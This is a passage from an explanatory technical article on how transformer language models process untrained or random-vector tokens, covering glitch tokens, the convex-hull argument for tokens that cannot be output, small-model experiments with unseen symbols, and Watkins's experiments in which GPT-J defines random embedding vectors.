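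The calculation changes in models with a different attention design. Qwen2.5 models add learned biases to the queries, keys and values, so these are the same for every near-zero token. GPT-OSS was trained with an extra term in the softmax denominator, according to *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026), so a near-zero query gives equal weights that add up to less than 1. Some models also apply RMSNorm to the queries and keys. With weights of typical size, this second normalisation would bring the example row's query back to roughly a tenth of full size, but the value would stay almost at zero.

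### How the layers write context into the position

The head outputs pass through another learned matrix, and the model adds the result to the residual stream. For the near-zero token, the stream held a vector of length 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. The attention block adds an average of the context, which has an ordinary length, so the sum is almost entirely context. The next normalisation layer rescales the sum to full size, and the feed-forward block processes it like any other vector. In the second layer, the position therefore has a query, key and value of ordinary length, all derived from the text before it.

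If the near-zero token comes first in the text, it can attend only to itself. The block then adds a tiny vector that normalisation has already enlarged up to 316 times. With weights of typical size, the vector at that position reaches an ordinary length within two or three layers, but it is an amplified version of the token's leftover noise. Many models avoid this case by always placing an opening marker before the text.

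A random, untrained embedding stays in the residual stream while every layer adds to it. Hang and colleagues derived the size of the layers' total contribution at the start of training, and their measurements matched the formula. With standard starting weights, the contribution is about √d times as long as the embedding, where d is the number of entries in the vector. For d = 2,048, that is about 45 times. The ratio will differ in a trained model, but the calculation shows how the original embedding can become a small part of the final vector.

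The noise also acts indirectly, by changing the layers' outputs. GPT-J's first feed-forward block has 16,384 units, and each computes a dot product with the incoming vector. A noise row activates many of these units weakly, in a combination that probably never arose in training, and the block adds the result to the residual stream. Later attention blocks add information from the surrounding text, and what they add depends partly on these arbitrary features.

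### Measurements with random vectors and added noise

No one appears to have directly measured attention to tokens known to be absent from training. *GlitchProber* (2024) compares attention to glitch tokens and normal tokens in Llama 2, but glitch tokens are not necessarily untrained.

The closest evidence for noise rows comes from *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), which inserted random vectors into the input of trained Llama and Qwen models. The vectors had the same average and standard deviation as the numbers in each model's embedding matrix. For L random vectors and n ordinary tokens, the share of a head's attention that goes to the random vectors is

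w = L / (L + n·e^g),

where g measures how much higher the ordinary tokens score. More exactly, it is the logarithm of their average exponentiated score minus the same quantity for the random vectors. The formula follows directly from the definition of softmax, so it also holds for untrained tokens. One untrained token among 99 others takes 1% of the attention if g = 0, about 0.14% if g = 2 and about 7% if g = −2.

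If random vectors receive a share w of a head's attention, the head's output is (1 − w) times what it would have been without them, plus their attention-weighted values. A head that gives an untrained token little attention therefore loses little ordinary information and adds little random content to its output.

The researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B 500 mathematics problems, each followed by random vectors. As the model wrote its answer, the attention per random vector fell, while the attention per question token stayed comparatively steady. Each new word adds an ordinary token, which increases n, and the measured g also broadly rose. The random vectors made the model's predictions less certain for the first few tokens, and then the answer settled on one course.

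Two models still solved most of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when random vectors were placed before the question. Accuracy fell from 95.5% to 94.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and from 85.8% to 76.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. However, both models still had the whole question in ordinary tokens, whereas an untrained token may take the place of a word the text needs.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, added random noise to the embedding of a word that the model needed. They prompted GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". To predict "Mary", the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice. The noise was added to the second "John" and had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings.

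One attention head in the first layer normally attends from the second "John" to the first, but this pattern largely disappeared with the noise. In later layers, a group of heads copies the name that should come next. These heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary" in clean sentences, but with the noise they split it between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. The noised vector still contained some of the original row, so an untrained row would presumably carry even less information.

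### Why the answer is still fluent

Suppose a user asks a model to explain an untrained token to a child. Only one position in the prompt starts from an untrained row. The other tokens show that the text is a request in English for an explanation a child can follow. The next word depends on the final vector h at the last position. That position usually starts from a trained row and receives most of its information from other trained rows.

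The softmax would produce valid probabilities from any h, including one that makes random words likely. The text is fluent because the trained layers still work mostly on familiar input, so they produce an h similar to those they produced in training. Such an h gives high probability to words that fit the grammar and the type of text. Each word the model writes becomes an ordinary token in the context for the next one, so the untrained token makes up a shrinking part of the input.

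The network lacks the information that the token should have supplied. In Zhang and Nanda's sentences, the heads that copy names still gave nearly half of their attention to the two names, so suitable candidates were still available, but the noise had removed most of the evidence for choosing between them. Similarly, a prompt for a definition does not determine what should be defined, and models produce definitions even for random vectors that belong to no token. The noise, chance matches with learned features and the rest of the prompt then influence which subject the model defines.

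A model could in principle learn to recognise an untrained vector and reply that it cannot read the word, but not from ordinary training, because the token for that vector never appears in the training input.

This explanation depends on the rest of the prompt, because a text of mostly untrained tokens gives the layers little familiar input. Land and Bartolo note that under-trained tokens can lead to garbled output as well as hallucination. If the explanation is right, a near-zero row should also behave roughly like a missing word, while a noise row should add some arbitrary content. The calculations support this difference, but none of the measurements above compares the two kinds of row.

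### Why the model may be unable to output the token

To repeat a token, the model must turn the token's embedding row into a final vector h that gives the same token the highest logit. It normally learns to do this from the token's occurrences in the training data. In an untied model, a noise row is distinct enough to identify its token, but the layers have never learned to connect that noise with the token's output row. Repetition is even harder for tokens with near-zero rows, because the model computes almost the same thing from any two of them, so its output barely depends on which one the user typed.

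Training also makes an absent token harder to output by lowering its logit at every position, as the previous section explained. Some models, including GPT-J, add a separate learned bias to each logit. For an absent token, the gradient of the loss with respect to this bias is the token's predicted probability p_k, which is always positive, so gradient descent can only lower the bias.

#### The convex-hull argument

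A further explanation concerns the arrangement of the output rows. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all, such as the triangle around three points. Suppose the output row u₀ lies inside the hull of the other rows. It is then a weighted average of them, u₀ = a₁u₁ + … + a_n·u_n, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Taking the dot product with h gives

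u₀·h = a₁(u₁·h) + … + a_n(u_n·h).

An inner token's output vector is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, so its logit is the same weighted average of their logits. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so for any final hidden state h, at least one other token scores at least as high. A model that always picks the highest logit therefore never outputs the inner token, except possibly in a tie.

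For example, three tokens have output rows (4, 0), (−2, 3) and (−2, −3), and a fourth has (1, 0), which lies inside the triangle they form. For h = (1, 1), the outer tokens have logits of 4, 1 and −5, and the inner token has 1. For h = (−1, 0), the outer logits are −4, 2 and 2, and the inner one is −1. The inner token never has the highest logit, though a program that samples from the probabilities can still select it occasionally.

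*Stolen Probability* (2020) proved this result for language models in general. The post *Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random* later applied it to glitch tokens. Its "Interior Conjecture" is that the tokens that GPT models fail to repeat are inside the hull. The idea came from Rumbelow and Watkins's observation, in their earlier description of these tokens, that many of them are close to the centroid, the average of all embedding rows.

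The post used an indirect test because computing the hull in 4,096 dimensions was not feasible. The test drew 3 million random directions and recorded which of GPT-J's 50,257 token embeddings had the highest dot product with each. A token inside the hull can never have the highest dot product. In the test, 510 tokens never had it, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 candidate glitch tokens on Rumbelow and Watkins's list. In a control with 50,257 random vectors, every vector had the highest dot product at least 16 times.

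The result is suggestive, but failing to win does not prove that a token is inside the hull, because the token may win only in a narrow range of directions that the sample missed. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 also never won. Many of these occur regularly as tokens of their own, as "b" does in "option (b)", so GPT-J must be able to output at least some of them. The proof also concerns output rows without a bias, whereas GPT-J adds a bias to each logit. GPT-J's input and output rows are separate, so a token's position among the input rows does not determine whether the model can output it.

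#### How often tokens are inside the hull

More exact tests have found few such tokens. In *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022) tested each token for an h that gives it the highest logit, with biases included. If a quick search failed, they used linear programming, which can prove that no such h exists. They found no impossible tokens in seven language models, including GPT-2. Thirteen of 143 translation models had some, mostly rare fragments and odd characters. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) applied the same code to two more transformer language models and found none.

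The number of dimensions explains much of this. For an inner row, some other row must score higher in every direction, which is less likely in a space with more dimensions. For 10,000 random output rows, Grivas and colleagues expect no impossible tokens above about 30 dimensions, and large language models have thousands. Williams (2024) argues in *Stolen Attention in Transformers* that the effect matters more inside attention, where each head uses far fewer dimensions. Google's PaLM-540B, for instance, has 18,432 dimensions per embedding but only 256 per head. By this argument, the near-zero row's key can never receive the most attention if the other keys surround the origin.

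A token outside the hull can still be hard to output. *A mechanistic explanation for SolidGoldMagikarp like tokens* looked in GPT-2 for tokens that don't get the highest score even when h points along their own output row. This happens when a longer row points in a similar direction. In GPT-2 small, for example, when h points along the row of " TheNitrome", the token " pione" scores higher than " TheNitrome" does. To output such a token, the model would have to produce an h that points slightly away from the token's row. The post also lists many tokens as impossible to output, which conflicts with the results of Grivas and colleagues. Its author has since warned that a bug in the code changes the conclusions, and that there are probably fewer impossible tokens and more hard ones.

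The way training moves output rows also suggests that absent tokens are hard for the network to output, rather than impossible. The gradient pushes their output rows away from the hidden vectors. If the rows move far enough, they end up at the edge of the cloud, on the side opposite the usual h, and not in the middle, as the Interior Conjecture guessed. An h pointing toward them would then give one of them the highest logit, but training has shaped the layers to produce vectors on the other side. Grivas and colleagues likewise suggest that some tokens may be possible in theory but very hard for the network to reach, and they found that rare tokens generally required the longest search.

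## Small transformers tested on symbols absent from training

Researchers usually have to infer which tokens never occurred in a released language model's training text. When they train a small model themselves, they can keep chosen tokens out of the data and then test the model on them. In such experiments, transformers learned to compare untrained symbols with each other but had much more trouble outputting one.

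### Comparing unseen symbols

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues studied template tasks in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2024). A template is a string with placeholders, and each training example replaces them with randomly chosen symbols. The simplest task has two templates, αα labelled +1 and αβ labelled −1. The training data might contain AA, BB, AB and BA. The test uses C and D, which never occurred in training, and the correct labels are +1 for CC and −1 for CD. In another task, the model reads a short program such as "α=1; β=-1; print(α)" and must give the printed value whatever the variables are called.

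To label CC correctly, the model only has to detect that both positions hold the same token. Attention can make this comparison directly because it scores pairs of positions. The vectors don't need to carry meaning for this, only to be distinct. Two copies of C match each other as well as two copies of A do, and the random vectors for C and D are nearly at right angles.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can learn any task of this kind, provided that the label is a number and no string fits two templates. With high probability, the error on unseen symbols is at most

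C·√(log(1/δ)/n) + C·√(1/ρ),

where n is the number of training examples, δ sets how often the bound may fail, C is a constant that depends on the task, and ρ measures the diversity of the symbols. If two placeholders draw on N equally likely symbols, each symbol has a probability of 2/N of appearing in an example, and ρ is N/2. Using four times as many symbols therefore halves the second term.

The proof assumes an extremely wide network in which training changes only the last layer. All the embedding rows keep their random starting values, so seen and unseen symbols both have random, untrained vectors. This makes the task easier than in an ordinary model, where training changes the rows of the tokens that appear in the training data.

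In the experiments, Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained every weight of a two-layer transformer. The error on unseen names fell as they increased the number of variable names along with the number of examples. They then added one trainable number, a, to each attention head, replacing the product of its key and query matrices, W_K·W_Qᵀ, with W_K·W_Qᵀ + aI. The identity matrix I leaves a vector unchanged, so the extra term compares two positions' vectors directly. With this change, the model needed about a tenth as much data on several tasks.

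### Copying an unseen symbol

A language model often has to answer with a symbol from the prompt instead of a number. In the simplest copying task, the correct output is the single symbol given as input. The model trains on A, B and C, and is then tested on whether it answers D with D.

Boix-Adserà and colleagues analysed this task for a network with tied embeddings and one attention block. They proved that the speed at which early training reduces the loss on an unseen symbol approaches zero as the embedding dimension d grows, even if the loss on the training symbols falls at a steady rate.

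The proof relies on random vectors being nearly at right angles. With one input token, all attention goes to that token, so the block multiplies its embedding by a matrix M. Early training on the symbol A adds roughly a multiple of e_A·e_Aᵀ to M, where e_A is A's embedding row. For any input x, this contributes a multiple of (e_A·x)e_A to the output. When the input is A, the contribution points along A's own vector, as it should. It still points along A's vector when the input is D, but it is very short, and D's own logit rises only in proportion to (e_A·e_D)², which is about 1/d for random rows of length 1.

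Averaged over n training symbols, an early step raises a seen symbol's own logit by about 1/n + 1/d and an unseen symbol's by about 1/d, in units that depend on the learning rate. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 symbols, the increases are about 0.01024 for a seen symbol and 0.00024 for an unseen one. With 10,000 symbols, they are about 0.00034 and 0.00024, so copying transfers much better to unseen symbols. In the theorem, the dimension grows while the number of symbols stays fixed, and more varied training data should weaken the effect.

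Adding one trainable number, b, to each attention head lets a transformer learn to copy symbols absent from training. This changes the product of the value and output matrices from W_V·W_Oᵀ to W_V·W_Oᵀ + bI, so the head adds b times the embedding of whatever it attends to. Learning to copy A, B and C increases b, which raises the logit for an unseen symbol D by the same amount when D is the input. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that the loss on unseen symbols then falls at a rate that does not vanish as the embedding dimension grows.

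Their plots agree with both results. The standard transformer did worse on unseen symbols as its embedding dimension increased, while the modified one learned to copy them. The researchers trained for 1,000 passes through the data and kept the model from the pass that scored best on a separate set of unseen symbols, so a poorly chosen stopping point does not explain the standard transformer's failure.

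The proofs cover only the beginning of training, in a network without feed-forward blocks or a residual stream. Still, the change to the heads seems compatible with ordinary text. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles with both extra numbers in each head, its perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better) fell from 16.83 to 16.40.

### Logic problems with unseen names

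*To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems that require both comparing and copying. Each problem gives rules, facts and a query, such as "If A then B. Facts: A. Query: B?" The model has to write out its reasoning, one derived fact at a time, and then answer yes or no. The problems contain 5 to 20 symbols and up to 40 rules.

The researchers trained ten-layer transformers with 60 to 75 million parameters and tied embeddings. The vocabulary included 100 tokens that never occurred in training and 150, 600, 2,400 or 9,600 symbols that did. They tested each model on 2,048 problems with only seen symbols, with an unseen symbol as the query, and with unseen symbols throughout.

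All the models did well on seen symbols, but the standard transformer failed when even one symbol was unseen. In one example, the rules were "If enchanting then U" and "If perfect then silly", where U stands for the unseen token. The only fact was "enchanting" and the query was U, so the correct answer was yes. The model miscopied the first rule as "If enchanting then perfect", invented another rule that led to "ugliest", derived "silly", and answered no. In another problem, the model left U out when it copied the list of given facts. Its reasoning was wrong even though it kept the correct format. In most errors, the model answered no when the correct answer was yes, as one would expect if it cannot write down the fact that proves the query.

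Problems with several unseen symbols posed a further difficulty because the tied rows of the unseen tokens had collapsed to nearly the same vector. In "If U1 then U2. Facts: U1. Query: U2?", the model receives almost the same input for U1 and U2, so it can hardly distinguish the fact from the query.

The shared output gradient described earlier causes this collapse. Lazić and colleagues proved a related result for gradient descent with weight decay. If u_i and u_j are the rows of two tokens that never occur, each training step multiplies the distance between them by at most

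1 − ηλ + ηr²p,

where η is the learning rate, λ the decay setting, r the greatest possible length of the final hidden vector, and p the highest probability the model gives to either token. The rows move closer whenever r²p is less than λ, which happens once the model has learned that these tokens never come next.

With the AdamW optimizer, the unseen rows had much higher cosine similarities to each other than the seen rows did, especially in models that normalise the final vector. This happened even without weight decay, though stronger decay made it more severe. Cosine similarity is better evidence that the rows point the same way than a shrinking distance, which is not enough on its own because weight decay brings any two vectors closer by shortening both.

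### Architectures and training methods that helped

Lazić and colleagues tried to solve the copying problem with a change similar to that of Boix-Adserà and colleagues. Their "copy attention" uses separate heads that take a weighted average of the original embedding rows of the tokens in the prompt and add it to the final vector. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, that token's row increases the token's logit without passing through the feed-forward blocks.

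To prevent the collapse, Lazić and colleagues either froze all the embeddings at their random starting values or periodically replaced them with new random values. In the second method, they replaced the embeddings every 100 steps, either throughout the 50,000 steps of training or only for the first 10,000. This method comes from *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting* (2023), which used it to prepare models for new languages with new tokens.

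| Embedding rows during training | Standard transformer | With copy attention |
|---|---|---|
| Updated normally | Fails with one or more unseen symbols | Handles an unseen query after training on 9,600 symbols, but fails if all symbols are unseen |
| Frozen | Handles unseen symbols | Handles them more accurately, or after training on fewer symbols |
| Reset throughout training | Handles them after training on enough symbols | Handles them |
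| Reset for the first 10,000 steps | Fails once the resets stop | Handles them, except after training on only 150 symbols |

With copy attention and normally updated rows, the models trained on 600 and 2,400 symbols could also handle an unseen query early in training, but later lost the ability. More varied symbols therefore helped the models both learn a general method and keep it.

Collapse makes unseen symbols harder to distinguish, but how much harm it does depends on the rest of the network. In the last row of the table, the embeddings of unseen symbols collapsed again after the resets stopped, to a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the models with copy attention could still tell them apart. Vectors with that similarity are about 26 degrees apart, and the attention heads had apparently learned to use the remaining difference.

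Freezing all the rows also changes several conditions at once. The unseen rows stay distinct, the output gradient can't push them away from the usual final vectors, and the seen rows stay random too, so the network trains on random vectors. Freezing or resetting only the rows of the logic symbols gave Lazić and colleagues worse results on unseen symbols than freezing or resetting all rows. They had expected the opposite and could not explain the result.

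In language models with 4 to 16 layers trained on web text, freezing embeddings raised the loss considerably, while copy attention lowered it slightly. With tied embeddings, freezing the input rows also freezes the output rows, which may account for part of the increase.

### Models trained on random vectors

A random embedding row might be harmful because it contains no information, or because the network never learned to use it. One way to tell which is to train a network on random vectors from the start.

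Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, gave each token a new random vector in every training sequence and used that vector for both input and output throughout the sequence. The model therefore can't learn during training which vector will stand for "e" or for a space, and has to predict from how tokens repeat within the sequence. It gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability because their letters repeat in the same pattern.

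The model had 150 million parameters and read individual characters. At first, its perplexity was about ten times that of a standard model. After 511 characters, its perplexity was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for the standard model. Huang and colleagues also trained a small additional network to identify which real letter the model associated with each symbol. On English text encrypted with a substitution cipher, this network's guesses were 99.6% correct on average by the end of the sequence.

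With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly, because few tokens occur more than once in a 512-token text. Huang and colleagues proved that a model of this type can approach the predictions of a standard one, but the text length required for their guarantee grows roughly in proportion to vocabulary size. It is about 250 times as long for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens as for one of 130 characters.

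The models trained on random vectors did better than standard ones at tasks with arbitrary symbols. In one task, the prompt listed pairs of symbols and the model had to give the partner of one of them. With the large vocabulary and a varied collection of text, the standard model was right 21% of the time and the model with random vectors 92%. On a task that required rearranging symbols by example, they scored 23% and 56%. The standard model did worse even though it had trained embedding rows for its symbols, so good rows don't make up for a lack of practice in treating symbols as arbitrary.

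A transformer can therefore compare, look up or copy symbols that have random vectors if its training requires this, but it cannot use a token's meaning until the context gives enough clues to it. Huang and colleagues consider their model unsuitable for practical use because a prompt would have to define every word and fact the model needed.

#### Fixed vectors without a meaning

A network can learn what a token's arbitrary vector stands for if that vector stays the same throughout training. Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, trained models of about 1.7 billion parameters with fixed input vectors. Each vector was the token's ID written as 16 binary digits and repeated 128 times to fill 2,048 dimensions. Training never changed these vectors, but it did update the rows of the separate output matrix.

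After 100 billion training predictions, four versions of this design correctly predicted the last word of 42.3 to 44.5% of the passages in LAMBADA, a test that requires understanding a longer context. A model with learned embeddings scored 47.7%. On PIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday physical situations, the versions with fixed codes scored 70.5 to 71.5%, and the model with learned embeddings scored 72.7%. Bochkov trained each large model only once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance.

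The version with the best LAMBADA score rescaled the codes to the usual starting length of an embedding row, about 0.9. Without rescaling, a code with eight ones has a length of 32. The codes are not random. Token IDs may carry some information about frequency, because byte-pair encoding adds common pairs first. But a version that scrambled the digits scored only about half a percentage point lower on LAMBADA than the version with plain codes. Bochkov did not test frozen random numbers at this scale.

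*Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings* (2025) replaced each token's embedding row with a fixed image of black-and-white noise. The model still learned, but 5 to 10 times more slowly. *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) froze only the rows of rare tokens at their random starting values in a six-layer transformer. The model's predictions of frequent tokens improved, which suggests that leaving some rows random does not damage the rest of the model.

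In all these models, the network learned to use the fixed vectors by training on text that contained their tokens. An untrained token also has a fixed vector that identifies it, but no layer has learned to use that vector. The results therefore suggest that the main problem is the layers' lack of training on it, although collapse and low output scores add difficulties that depend on the rows themselves.

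#### Losing the ability during training

At the start of training, every embedding row is random, so a network can rely only on context. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) examined whether this early ability to use context survives. They used training checkpoints from MultiBERTs, a set of models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. In sentences such as "The dog is happy", they replaced the noun and the adjective with random vectors. They then trained a simple classifier to identify each word as a noun or an adjective from the model's internal vectors.

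In English grammar, the position alone makes the answer clear. Early in training, the classifier often identified the random words correctly, but by the end its accuracy had fallen to chance. In sentences with the two words swapped, such as "The happy is dog", the model's vectors increasingly reflected each word's usual part of speech instead of its position. Anand and colleagues also found this early rise and later fall in accuracy with random vectors in Pythia-1.4B, which, like the models discussed so far, continues text.

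The decline may occur because the network stops relying on context once the embedding rows contain the answer. It may also occur because training moves the other rows away from their starting values, which leaves random vectors unlike the ones the network now processes. The two changes happen together, so the decline alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

In a small artificial grammar task, Anand and colleagues found that periodically resetting the rows preserved the ability, and the models could handle random vectors not used in any reset. Resetting the rows only early in training could also be enough. The resulting models used learned information for common tokens and context for rare ones. In the logic problems of Lazić and colleagues, early resets without copy attention had no lasting effect. The results may differ partly because Anand and colleagues tested new random vectors,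 while the logic problems used the model's own untrained rows, which had collapsed again.

### From small models to large ones

Collapsed rows also occur in larger models. Google's Gemma 3 models have tied embeddings and 99 tokens that the developers deliberately left unused. Lazić and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity among these tokens' rows in the instruction-tuned versions. It was 0.78 in the 1-billion-parameter model, but 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24 in the models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For 100 ordinary tokens, the averages were between 0.01 and 0.09. The unused tokens' rows are much more distinct in the three larger Gemma models, so a small model with nearly identical rows exaggerates the problem there.

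They also fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter model on logic problems with 80 symbols. When the symbols were English adjectives or letters, the model reached about 90% accuracy in under 500 steps. With unused tokens, it needed about 5,000. Collapse may be the cause, but adjectives and letters also have trained rows, which the model can already take as input and produce as output. Repeating the test with the unused rows reset to distinct random values would help separate these explanations.

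Many large models have untied embeddings, so their untrained input rows keep their random directions instead of collapsing. If such a model fails to output an untrained token, something other than collapsed input rows must be the cause.

The artificial tasks are also little help in estimating how often an untrained token would spoil an ordinary answer. In a logic problem, losing one symbol can break the whole chain of reasoning, whereas a long prompt may state the same information several times. The number of symbols needed in training is also specific to the task. A large model is trained on code with many invented variable names, which could give it practice with arbitrary symbols, but most of those names are made of several familiar tokens.

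Models can also fail on new names made entirely of trained tokens. In a separate experiment by Lazić and colleagues, every token had occurred in training and only the combinations were new. The models handled new names of familiar lengths well, but did worse when a name was even one token longer than any in training. Some cut the name short, and others confused names that began the same way. A large model's failure on a new name therefore does not by itself show that an untrained row is responsible.

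A trained network may still learn to handle unseen symbols later, even if a small model fails to. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with a method that resets embeddings at random, and it learned to use random vectors in a simple logic task. They present this as a proof of concept, and the task is far narrower than the open-ended questions people ask a language model.

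## Random vectors given to a trained model as words

A researcher can test how a large model handles a meaningless input by overwriting a token's embedding row with random numbers and then using the token in an ordinary prompt. Matthew Watkins (2023), in *Mapping the semantic void*, did this with GPT-J and prompted it to define the "word". GPT-J produced fluent, dictionary-style definitions, a large share of which described a person who is, or is not, a member of a group. Watkins published the experiments as blog posts without peer review, and much of the analysis came from readers' comments.

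### The GPT-J experiment

Watkins gave GPT-J the prompt "A typical definition of '…' is", with a random vector in place of the word, and the model continued the text. Watkins drew 100 vectors at each of 112 distances from the centroid, the average of all the embedding rows, which has a length of 1.718 in GPT-J. The distances ranged from 0.018 to about 22,000, while about 95% of the real tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. That would make 11,200 definitions, although the post elsewhere gives the total as 6,000.

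He then read the definitions, picked out recurring themes and counted them with lists of keywords. The counts therefore depend on one person's choice of themes. They are also rough, because the search appears to have matched keywords inside longer words. For example, "king", a keyword for royalty, would also match "striking", and "hole" would match "whole".

### Definitions by distance

The table gives the typical definitions at several distances. The last column is a calculation from the length of the centroid, not a measurement.

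| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions | Cosine similarity of two sampled vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A person who is not a member of a group | 0.997 |
| 0.5 | A person who is a member of a group | 0.92 |
| 1 | Mostly group membership, with some authority, abilities and states of being | 0.75 |
| 2 | Also royalty, religious groups, holes, animals and small objects | 0.42 |
| 5 to 10 | The widest variety, including small round things and pieces of cloth or metal | 0.11 to 0.03 |
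| Over 500 | Mostly a person in a group with some common characteristic | 0.00 |

Each sampled vector is the centroid plus an offset of length r in a random direction. In 4,096 dimensions, two random offsets are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the centroid. The cosine similarity of two sampled vectors is therefore about c²/(c² + r²), where c = 1.718 is the length of the centroid. Since normalisation removes most differences in length, this value roughly measures how similar two vectors are when they reach the first layer.

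Close to the centroid, GPT-J receives practically the same input 100 times, so it unsurprisingly gives the same answer. At distances of 5 to 10, the vectors have almost nothing in common, which fits the peak in the variety of answers there. That peak surprised Watkins because the real tokens lie much closer to the centroid. The formula can't explain why the variety falls again further out, where the vectors are even less alike.

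The results at distance 1 are the most relevant to untrained tokens, because the random vectors there match real rows in length and in distance from the centroid. In a later sample of 1,000 vectors from this region, Watkins classed 62.9% of the definitions as group membership. Another 13.4% were about being able to do something, 10.5% began with "to make", and 6.9% described states of being. Almost none of the definitions were as specific as those of ordinary words.

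Real tokens are no further apart than these random vectors. By the same formula, two real tokens also have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, yet GPT-J easily distinguishes " broccoli" from " transistor". Since the random vectors have the same lengths and distances as real tokens, the generic answers must come from the random vectors' directions, which training never connected to a meaning.

### The apparent shells

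Random points in a high-dimensional space lie at nearly the same distance from any given reference point, so they form a hollow shell around whichever point is chosen. Watkins initially described GPT-J's tokens as lying where two such shells intersect, one of radius 2 around zero and one of radius 1 around the centroid. Readers pointed out that a single cloud of random points would also fit this description. One of them, leogao, generated 10,000 random vectors of 1,000 numbers each around a point away from zero. Their lengths clustered near 100, and their distances from their own average clustered around a much smaller value.

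Simple arithmetic reproduces the GPT-J figures. If each row is the centroid plus a random offset of length 1, its length is √(1.718² + 1²) = 1.99, and two rows are about √2 = 1.41 apart. Watkins measured lengths of about 2 and an average separation of 1.419. He had suspected that some kind of repulsion kept the tokens apart, but later added a note to the post accepting that random offsets are enough to explain the distances.

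The length of the centroid is still unexplained. The reader Dmitry Vaintrob noted that the average of many unrelated random vectors should be much shorter than the vectors themselves. For 50,257 vectors, it should be about 1/224 as long. The geometry also doesn't explain why the definitions so often mention groups, holes and royal families.

### Changing the prompt

An appendix to *Mapping the semantic void* reports two other prompts, "According to the dictionary, '…' means" and the same with the *Oxford English Dictionary*. Watkins tested 50 random vectors at each of 18 distances.

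At distance 0.1 from the centroid, the first prompt gave "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90% of the time, and the second gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95% of the time. The answer there depends on the prompt at least as much as on the vector, perhaps because "means" more naturally introduces the definition of a verb.

At distances of about 1.5 or more from the centroid, the familiar themes returned, including the clergy, states of confusion and small objects, some almost word for word. With the first dictionary prompt, about half of the definitions at distance 500 were about group membership, and over three quarters at 10,000. The differently worded prompts therefore led to similar answers far from the centroid, but not near it.

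### Moving real words step by step

The project grew out of an earlier study of spelling, in which Watkins shifted the embeddings of real tokens to change the first letter GPT-J gave for them. Small shifts left GPT-J's definitions of the tokens intact. With larger shifts, its definition of " hatred" changed from "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility" to a circular definition, and then to one describing a person who is not a member of a particular group. Shifts in random directions had the same effect.

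Watkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, moved the vectors for ten words along straight lines from the centroid through their embedding rows. The model interpreted " Broccoli" as a vegetable at distances from about 0.53 to 145 from the centroid, although the word's own row is at about 1. Just below 0.53, the model interpreted the vector as a member of the British royal family, and closer still, as a member or non-member of a group. Beyond 145, it also interpreted the vector as a group member. Most of the other words lost their meaning at around half their normal distance when moved inward and between about 120 and 230 when moved outward.

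At a distance of 0.53, the word's own offset makes up about 30% of the vector's length, and the rest is the centroid that all tokens share. GPT-J evidently needs only a moderate share of the learned direction to identify the word. Far from the centroid, meaning is lost for a different reason. Between distances of 10 and 1,000, the vector's direction hardly changes, so the first layer receives nearly the same normalised input, and only the vector's size relative to what the layers add to it changes.

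*Mapping the semantic void II* also reports definitions at nine points between each pair of the ten words. The meaning usually switched about halfway. The definitions from " purple" to " radio", for example, went from a mixture of red and blue to a colour the eye can't see, then a person outside a particular group, then a broadcast station. A few midpoint definitions combined both words, such as a trumpet-like instrument from Laos and Cambodia, but most did not. An unfamiliar vector close to two known words may therefore produce a definition that fits neither.

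### Fifteen other models

A further post, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (Watkins, 2024), extended the test to fifteen other open models: two GPT-2 models, seven Pythia models, four OpenLLaMA models, Mistral 7B and StableLM 3B. None had been trained as a chat assistant. Watkins tested 50 random vectors at each distance and adjusted the range of distances for models whose tokens lie unusually close to or far from the centroid. The average distance from the centroid is about 0.17 for Mistral's tokens and 3.4 for those of the smallest GPT-2.

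Group membership was the most common theme overall. Eight of the sixteen models, including GPT-J, used the same sentence to define at least one vector as someone outside the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. Nine produced "a person who is not a member of the clergy". Small round things, holes, and pieces of wood or metal also appeared in most of the model families.

The pattern is therefore not unique to GPT-J, but the fifteen models are not independent evidence for it, because the seven Pythia models differ mainly in size and all the models were trained on large collections of web text that probably overlap. Watkins offered speculative explanations for the themes, for instance that genealogical records kept by the Latter-day Saints church had entered the training data, but he tested none of them.

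The models differed most at extreme distances. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B gave definitions about groups up to a distance of 100, and Pythia 12B did so up to 500. Beyond those distances, their output became nonsense and stray punctuation.

### Normalisation or a default answer

Several readers suspected that normalisation caused the vague definitions. One of them, jacob_drori, proposed a mechanism in a comment on *Mapping the semantic void II*, but stressed that he had not checked it. In his proposal, an early attention head marks the position of the inserted vector as the word to define. At the end of the prompt, a later head attends to the marked position and copies the relevant information from it.

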